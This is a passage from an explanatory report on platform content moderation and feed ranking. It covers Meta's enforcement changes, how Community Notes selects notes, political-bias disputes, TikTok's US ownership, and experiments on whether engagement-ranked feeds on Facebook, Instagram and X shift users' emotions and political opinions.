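The last figure is about three times the first, but in between, Meta changed how reviewers label the samples, so the policy may account for only part of the rise. At least some of it comes from the policy, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to "changes we made to reduce mistakes". Figures in later reports will be even harder to compare, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence.

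A campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), found much larger increases in a narrower area. It used AI to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments on 100 members of Congress, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, from the six months before and after the change. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) reported that abusive comments of all kinds tripled. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025.

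Both could be right, since abuse of a hundred politicians can rise sharply without changing an average taken over all of Facebook. But CCDH's figures are counts, not rates, and a new administration's first months may have drawn more comments of every kind. In a similar dispute, the Anti-Defamation League reported a surge of antisemitic comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress, and a Meta spokesman told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that the league's own document showed a fall in their rate. CCDH's increases are too large to ignore, but comparing totals cannot show whether weaker enforcement or angrier politics caused them.

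The effect of bringing back political posts is clearer in the data. Starting in 2021, Meta gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking posts it classified as political. *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) used Meta's research database to track 2.5 million posts by Italian politicians and fringe accounts from 2021 to late 2025. The study applied two statistical methods for detecting sudden shifts in a series and kept only the shifts that both found. Average views per post for re-elected members of parliament fell from about 53,000 to 15,000, a drop of 72%. The decline began in autumn 2021, about ten months before Meta announced the policy worldwide. After Meta reversed the policy, reach recovered to 65% of its earlier level, with the upward shift detected in March 2025.

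Meta wanted people to see less politics, and its policy is a likely cause of the fall and partial recovery, since both roughly match its timetable. A second drop, in January 2023, came after an Italian election and may partly reflect fading interest. In Italy, elected politicians lost a good deal of their audience, while fringe accounts, many of them hostile to vaccines and established institutions, increased their total weekly reach. These accounts lost a little reach per post but posted much more often.

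*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news publishers also lost visibility. By September 2025, Meta had committed to treating political posts more like other posts in *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025).

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes began at Twitter as Birdwatch, and Meta based its own version on X's published algorithm. Volunteers propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Choosing which notes to publish by simple majority would let the larger political camp control what the public sees.

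Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the solution. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and the model explains each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model infers a viewpoint for each rater and note from which raters tend to agree with each other, without being given labels for left or right. If raters of one viewpoint love a note and those of the other reject it, the viewpoint term accounts for the difference, so popularity with one side adds little to the note's helpfulness score. The fitting procedure also penalises large helpfulness scores more than large viewpoint scores, which favours viewpoint as the explanation for ratings. In the core model, a note appears if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40. X has since added further models and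 checks.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all the raters are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.2. Note A gets an average rating of 0.9 from the large group and 0.1 from the small one, while note B gets 0.7 from both. A has the higher overall average, 0.82 to 0.70. If we ignore the penalties, the model gives A a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.4, and gives B a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0. Only B's helpfulness is high enough for the note to appear.

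The value built into this is agreement between people who usually disagree. That is reasonable to want from a correction, because readers may dismiss one that comes from the other side. But agreement differs from accuracy, and a correct note can fail because half the raters dislike its conclusion. This is most likely on the most divisive subjects.

Most proposed notes are never published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analysed 1.76 million notes on X in 2025 and found that more than 90% had never been published. Those that were published took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from over 100 days in 2022 but still far longer than most posts circulate. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published 6% of the 15,000 notes its US contributors had written. A low rate is partly deliberate, since many proposed notes are poor or duplicate one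 another.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied about 40,000 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note, comparing posts that received a public note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only about 12% and 13%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. Faster notes would reduce engagement more, but the system has to wait for ratings from people with different viewpoints.

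Under its old programme, Meta demoted posts based on fact-checkers' ratings. A note gives more information to readers who see it but does not demote the post, which keeps its reach unless those readers choose not to share it.

### The charge of political bias

Conservatives in the US have long accused platforms of suppressing them. Their best-known example is a New York Post story, published weeks before the 2020 election, about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Facebook limited the story's spread while it awaited fact-checking, and Twitter blocked links to it. News organisations later authenticated some of the laptop's emails. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* recounts that Zuckerberg afterwards stopped Meta from reducing the reach of posts that fact-checkers had yet to assess. Conservatives have a fair grievance that the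 platforms acted before the facts were established, but one story cannot establish a pattern of suppression.

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Twitter's later suspension rate was 4.4 times as high for users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag as for those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. A politically neutral rule that suspended people for sharing such links would therefore have suspended more conservatives, so unequal suspension rates alone don't prove bias.

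Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with other raters, because if fact-checkers lean left, their ratings of which sites are low-quality would bias the test. The difference remained with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and with ratings from Republicans alone. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

Community Notes provides a separate check because a note appears only if raters with different viewpoints accept it. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that notes marked 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

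This answers only the crude version of the objection. A rating of a whole site can be wrong about a particular story, since poor sites sometimes publish true stories and good sites false ones. People who accept every rating can still dispute whether a platform should punish misinformation at all, or punish it more than, say, harassment. Punishing a different offence could produce a different imbalance. Mosleh and colleagues also did not establish why Twitter suspended each account, so their results don't rule out bias in addition to the difference in sharing.

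The left also has complaints. *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content* (Clanton, 2024) reports an average from Accountable Tech, an advocacy group that asked five prominent accounts to share three months of their own data. Five accounts are too few to represent progressives, and without conservative accounts for comparison, the data cannot show that Meta treated the two sides differently. The fall itself is plausible given what happened to Italian politicians of all parties.

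Pro-Palestinian users complain of wrongful removals and hidden demotion. *Meta's Broken Promises* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) documented 1,050 cases of suppressed posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram in October and November 2023. In all but one, the content was peaceful support for Palestinians. The organization had publicly asked people to send in cases, so they show that suppression happened in many countries but not how often.

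An earlier review, which Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility and which was published in 2022, gives more insight into causes. It covered the violence of May 2021. The reviewers found that Meta had wrongly acted against more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that it had an automated classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. They found no intention to discriminate. The same written rule can thus affect one group more because the company built better detection for its language. Unlike in the situation Mosleh and colleagues describe, this inequality comes from enforcement, not from what users post.

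X says in *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* that it does not limit posts because of their authors' opinions. Even if X follows this policy, its rules can affect political groups unequally, because groups post different things and X's classifiers are more accurate on some groups' posts than on others'.

### Ownership as an editorial lever

Whoever owns a platform appoints the people who make these choices, and in the United States the Constitution protects many of the choices they make. Congress forced a change of ownership at TikTok with a 2024 law that required ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, to give up control of the US business or see the app banned. Lawmakers acted largely because they feared that the Chinese government could get Americans' data or influence what Americans saw on the app.

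The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. The US software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%, and other investors own the rest. The venture has authority over moderation in the US. It also promised to retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on US users' data, and to keep the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance's side of the business kept advertising and e-commerce.

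Retraining means fitting the model again, without writing a new algorithm, so that its predictions follow American users' behaviour. The effect on what those users see could be large or small. The announcement also did not specify how the venture would weigh the predictions. New owners could also change the feed without retraining, by rewriting the rules on which videos the system may recommend.

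Within days, users accused TikTok of suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration, including some about a fatal shooting by federal agents in Minneapolis. Some videos failed to upload or showed no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a US data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. A power failure should have affected cooking videos as much as political ones, so comparing videos on different subjects from those days would help test TikTok's explanation. To detect a lasting change, researchers would need records of what similar accounts saw before and after the retraining. Ideally, they would also have records from a country where the old model still ran, because changes in American news over the same months could also have affected what users saw.

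## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

Ranking by engagement serves users well only if they react mostly to posts they value. Researchers have checked this by asking people about individual posts in their feeds and comparing people's general values with those their feeds favour. In 2023, Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked feed to a chronological one overall, but they liked the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one.

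### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week audit of Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from followed accounts. Participants rated these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

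Someone who follows angry people will see anger under any ranking, which is why the audit needed the chronological baseline. But a difference from that baseline could reflect what users want. They might prefer the angrier tweets by the people they follow and have no way to ask for them. The question about whether users wanted similar tweets tests that possibility.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. The standard deviation here measures how widely the chronological tweets varied. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets, but also a little happier,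 so the algorithm seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general.

Users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), and they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Time spent therefore overstated how much users preferred the ranked feed and did not reflect their preference for the chronological feed's political tweets.

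The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and X has since replaced the algorithm. The audit also took place at a single point in time. Ranking affects whom people follow and what authors write over the years, so the chronological feed may already have reflected some of ranking's influence.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' answers. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted more like them, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, this feed contained more happiness, less anger, sadness and anxiety, and less hostility between political sides.

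The drawback was that users saw less of the other side, because nearly all the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, had raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%. The simulated feed also left readers feeling no better about their opponents than Twitter's feed did.

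A real platform might avoid some of this drawback, because it has far more than twenty tweets to choose from. Engagement ranking had already picked about half of the study's pool, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce in it. In another test, Milli and colleagues broke ties by favoring tweets less hostile to the other side, instead of at random. Hostile content then fell sharply without a rise in tweets from the user's own side. With only three possible scores, ties must have been common, so even this minor rule could change much of the feed.

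### The values X amplifies

A person can enjoy a post that conflicts with her values, or dislike one that expresses them. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore asked people about values instead of posts. They used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Many studies have tested this list across cultures.

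In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X, balanced by ethnicity, gender and party, reported how much each value mattered to them. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. In the study, a value counted as amplified if posts expressing it were more likely than other posts from followed accounts to reach the For You feed.

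Epstein and colleagues then compared each person's ordering of the 19 values with the ordering in the posts. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed. The average correlation was 0.302 for posts by followed accounts, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average was −0.150 for amplification. The table breaks these results down by party and adds the participants' own reactions.

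| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The average correlation of −0.150 is weak, far from a complete reversal of people's values. The replication confirmed the mismatch for Democrats and the gap between the parties. For Republicans, the correlation changed sign but stayed close to zero, so amplification was probably roughly unrelated to their values.

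X amplified posts about tradition, security in society and following rules, and it held back posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone. If Democrats care less about tradition than Republicans do, this tilt would suit them less even if X treated everyone alike, which could explain part of the party gap. Participants of both parties thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

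### The proposed loop from angry replies

People's likes and reposts matched their values quite well, but their replies did not. Epstein and colleagues propose that this difference contributes to the mismatch. A Democrat sees a post that offends her values and replies to object. The system then predicts that she will reply to similar posts, and because a predicted reply carries much more weight than a like, it ranks those posts higher in her feed. She objects to those too, which strengthens the prediction. Republicans seem to reply more often to posts that match their values, so the same process would distort their feeds less.

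The idea is plausible, but the evidence on replies is limited. The analysis of participants' own reactions covers 961 reactions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of reactions, which would be about 65 replies. The study also measured the values in the posts people answered, not whether the answers were angry. Stanford HAI overstated the result when it reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. For likes and reposts, which were much more common than replies, the paper found the opposite.

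A correlation also cannot show what caused the mismatch. X might favour posts that are popular across the whole platform, and the study found that the posts with the most reactions overall fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A Democrat could then see more posts she objects to without ever having replied to one. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more willing to reply to posts they dislike, but that he did not want to speculate. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much replies count in the ranking for a random group of users and see whether the values in their feeds shift.

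X's boost for replies between mutual follows was a change of this kind, though the company has not published an experiment. According to Bier, predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait, and the boost cut ragebait roughly tenfold. This supports the idea that replies were a large part of the problem. But the claim comes from the company, and we cannot tell from a fall in ragebait whether feeds now match users' values any better.

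### Letting users choose the values

If reactions are a poor guide to users' values, a platform could ask users what they value and rank posts by their answers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built such a system for X using the same 19 values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The system then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, as an engagement formula does.

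Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser that scores 5 for caring and 2 for reputation gets 5 − 1 = 4. A boast that scores 1 for caring and 6 for reputation gets 1 − 3 = −2 and drops down the feed. The model's scores are imperfect, but on about 4,500 posts they were closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual annotator's were.

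In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a values questionnaire. The system then re-ranked posts from their own For You feeds by one of their four most important values at a time. Participants saw this feed beside X's version, without labels, and chose the one they thought contained more of the value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised caring 89.7% of the time, but they recognised the value of not upsetting other people only 47.1% of the time, no better than chance.

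In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. People who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Recognition did not fall much further as people moved more sliders. The researchers made this comparison between one slider and several after seeing the data. Their main test, for a steady decline with each extra slider, found no significant effect. Still, one would expect a drop, since a feed that serves several values at once can show only a little of each.

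These experiments show that people can tell when a feed follows their settings. Because each participant took part in a single session, the experiments do not show whether people would prefer the feed or still use it after a month. For participants who had all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a random order would also be unrelated to X's.

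### Is behaviour the better guide?

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, partly because survey answers often fail to predict behaviour. On this view, someone who asks for serious reporting but reads gossip wants gossip, and a feed that gives her serious reporting suits how she likes to see herself rather than what she wants to read.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted in a feed with how they reacted to posts. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but their reactions showed no such preference.

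We can't estimate from this study how common the conflict is, because its final sample was 20 people and Kim and colleagues had deliberately screened out those who showed no gap between coins and reactions. A gap was also easy to show, since people only had to react to a low-quality post of a kind they had given one coin or none. Anyone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them a single coin.

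The interviews are more informative. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more. Participants also arranged 15 posts into a feed for an imaginary user, a task meant to reduce the pressure to look good. Most put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random orders did. However, people may choose worthier reading for an imaginary user than they want for themselves. Two participants wanted trustworthy posts but could not tell which sources were reliable, so their feeds closely resembled the engagement ranking. A platform that follows stated preferences would have to help such users find what they ask for.

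The case for behaviour also depends on people acting on their considered judgement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a model of when engagement reveals what users want. They treat a user as having a reflective side and an impulsive side. For the reflective side, the benefit of each further item is

benefit = I × v − W

where v is the item's value, W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing, and I falls as the session goes on and the user has had enough. If the reflective side makes every decision, a longer session means a happier user, and a platform can reasonably maximise engagement.

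Suppose every video is worth 5, the alternative is worth 2, and I drops from 1 to 0 after two videos. Each of the first two videos gives the user a net benefit of 3, and each later one reduces her total benefit by 2. A reflective user stops after two, with a total of 6. If she watches two more on impulse, her viewing doubles and her total falls to 2, but the platform records the longer session as the better one. In the model, engagement and benefit can also diverge without impulse, because one excellent video may leave a viewer satisfied enough to close the app.

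*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a similar split in an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off with those based on their ideal preferences, and were more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. If people act on those intentions to return, a company could reach opposite conclusions about which recommendations are better depending on whether it measures clicks or how many customers remain after a year.

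Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. So what people say can sometimes predict their later behavior better than their immediate reactions can.

Stated preferences also have practical problems, because they change and people rarely update their settings. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that asks people watching YouTube Shorts what they want more or less of. It then adjusts the feed by simulating viewing behaviour and adding and removing videos. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some received these prompts and the rest had to change their settings unprompted. The prompted group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, and the others almost never did. Videos that users wanted made up 49.3% of the prompted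 group's feeds and 20.3% of the others'.

The prompted group also spent 58.7% of their viewing time on videos they wanted, compared with 21.0% for the others. If people actually preferred the videos they had asked to avoid, the prompted group should have skipped much of what the extension brought them. The trial was tiny, and being asked about a preference may encourage people to act on it. Even so, the result suggests that some of the gap between what people say they want and what they watch comes from what feeds offer them.

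The sceptics are right that survey answers would make a poor feed on their own, because they are scarce and people often answer in ways that make themselves look good. But people's reactions to posts can mean quite different things. A repost is decent evidence of what someone values, at least on X, while a reply may be an objection. The evidence therefore best supports a modest change, in which platforms give less weight to ambiguous reactions, especially to political posts, and use surveys to find out which reactions are ambiguous.

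### Would a feed that matches users' values only echo them?

In the simulated Twitter feed, giving users what they asked for meant they saw less of their opponents, which is a reason to worry about doing so. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be a "very scary and dark reality," though he suspected that many people do want to see a range of views. His own results also suggest that a mismatch between a feed and its users' values is not always bad. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, so a feed that departs from those values may also expose them to other ways of thinking.

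Evidence that people choose variety is mixed. The feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants built mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, but the researchers had included both sides in the pool, and participants were choosing for someone else. Milli and colleagues discuss earlier Facebook research in which ranking by stated preference made posts from people of the user's own race or religion less dominant, whereas they found the opposite for politics. One explanation they suggest is that people often favour their own race or religion by reflex and correct this when they stop to think, but favour their own party partly on purpose. If so, asking people to reflect will not make their political feeds more varied.

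Matching values is also different from matching opinions, since a user who turns up "tolerance" or "caring" could see posts from either party. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues still suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level in the population, so that nobody can mute a competing value completely. They also suggest mixing in bridging posts, which express other values but appeal to people on both sides.

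Either measure would put some public benefit ahead of the user's own wishes, and users may notice. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial on the desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives designed to ease political division. With the alternatives, time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so X's own ranking was not the best at holding these users' attention. Across the five alternatives, people reported slightly worse experiences than those with their usual feeds, mainly because of two versions, one that inserted news and one that replaced political posts with posts that defied party stereotypes. A version that only reordered existing posts, raising constructive ones and lowering insults and outrage,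 produced no significant decline.

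## Can a feed change political opinions?

A feed can show people angrier posts without changing what they think about politics. Randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes. A randomised experiment on X in 2023 found that turning the ranking algorithm on made some opinions more conservative, but turning it off had no measurable effect on opinions.

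### Facebook and Instagram in chronological order

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. A random group of users was moved from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months, while a comparison group kept the platforms' own ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). They had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds to answer surveys and share records of their activity.

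The researchers worked with Meta, which could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who assessed the partnership, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had influenced the agenda enough to reduce the researchers' independence.

The chronological feed changed what people saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

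People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some of that time went to competitors. Over the whole study, the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2.2 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (about 5.6 hours).

None of this measurably changed their politics. Guess and colleagues had expected the chronological feed to reduce disagreement over issues and affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Neither changed significantly. They had also expected political knowledge and turnout to fall, but these didn't change significantly either.

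Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and they knew less about the news but were no less polarized. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023), cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

Guess and colleagues suggest several reasons for their result. Three months may be too short to change political attitudes, and findings from the US may not apply elsewhere. Participants' friends still used ranked feeds, so the algorithm could influence what those friends read and passed on.

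### What Meta changed during the experiment

The comparison group's feed changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day.

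The criticism matters most for the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced such content by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the changes probably affected only about the last seven weeks, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them.

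Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a reasonable defence of the finding on attitudes, because they did compare a chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was running that autumn. But the caveat left out the fact that the algorithm had changed partway through, and the experiment cannot show how a chronological feed would have compared with the ordinary version.

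### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues could study only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both leaving a ranked feed and switching to one. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could turn the algorithm on for some people and off for others without X's cooperation.

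The polling company YouGov recruited active US users in July 2023. About 76% had been using the default ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey. The table compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

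| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on (percentage points) | Turning it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
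| Followed any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

Every effect of turning the algorithm on was statistically significant except the one on following activists, which narrowly missed significance. None of the effects of turning it off was significant. About 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

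When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off moved opinion 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second comparison had about 3,760 people, three times as many as the first, so it would probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

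Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how polarized their feelings were. The sample was too small to compare parties reliably, but the changes in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The algorithm therefore seems to have influenced people's views on particular issues but not their party identification.

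### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues also examined what the algorithm promoted. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. Conservative posts had a larger share in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (17.1% compared with 14.6%). Liberal posts gained less (33.0% compared with 32.0%) but remained about twice as common as conservative posts.

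People who switched to the algorithm also began following more conservative activists. If they had opened the chronological feed at the end of the study, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. This comparison relies on the small group that ran the extension in the final survey.

These new follows are the researchers' main explanation for the asymmetry. Suppose a man uses the chronological feed to keep up with his football club and his local paper. He switches to the ranked feed, comes across a political commentator he likes and follows her. If he then turns the algorithm off, he will still see her posts. People who have used a ranked feed for years will have found many accounts this way, so a few weeks without the algorithm may not change much.

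The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. No participant turned the algorithm on and then off again, so we don't know how long the new opinions would have lasted. The difference in whom people followed was also fairly small. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Opinions might also last without any new follows, because people can remember an argument after its author disappears from their feed.

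The two starting groups may also have reacted differently because participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the groups consisted of different kinds of people. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured traits could still explain it. For example, someone who bothers to turn off a default may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it.

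Gauthier and colleagues also had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. About 85% said they had, always or most of the time. The figure was 89% among those running the extension, whose settings the researchers could see. People who ignored their assignment would tend to make the measured effects too small, so they are unlikely to have created the shift in opinion.

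It is less clear how far the results apply beyond X in the summer of 2023. Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year earlier and endorsed Trump a year later, and X has since replaced its algorithm. A feed's political slant can also change direction. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 artificial accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. TikTok gradually showed more left-leaning videos to the accounts simulating an interest in US politics, whereas several earlier audits had found that it favoured right-leaning ones. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the difference.

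### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including what the posts are about, who wrote them and how entertaining they are. In their experiment, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how much political hostility people saw. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

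Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feeds on X as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

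The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. For three days the researchers left the feeds alone. For the next seven, they pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. Each group had its own comparison group with unchanged feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Most participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought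 the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts, measured after a one-week experiment, to about three years of change in American affective polarization. That long-term change is slow, at about 0.6 degrees a year according to Stray and colleagues. The comparison also doesn't show how long the effect lasts, since participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment. The effects on mood seem to have been brief. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions.

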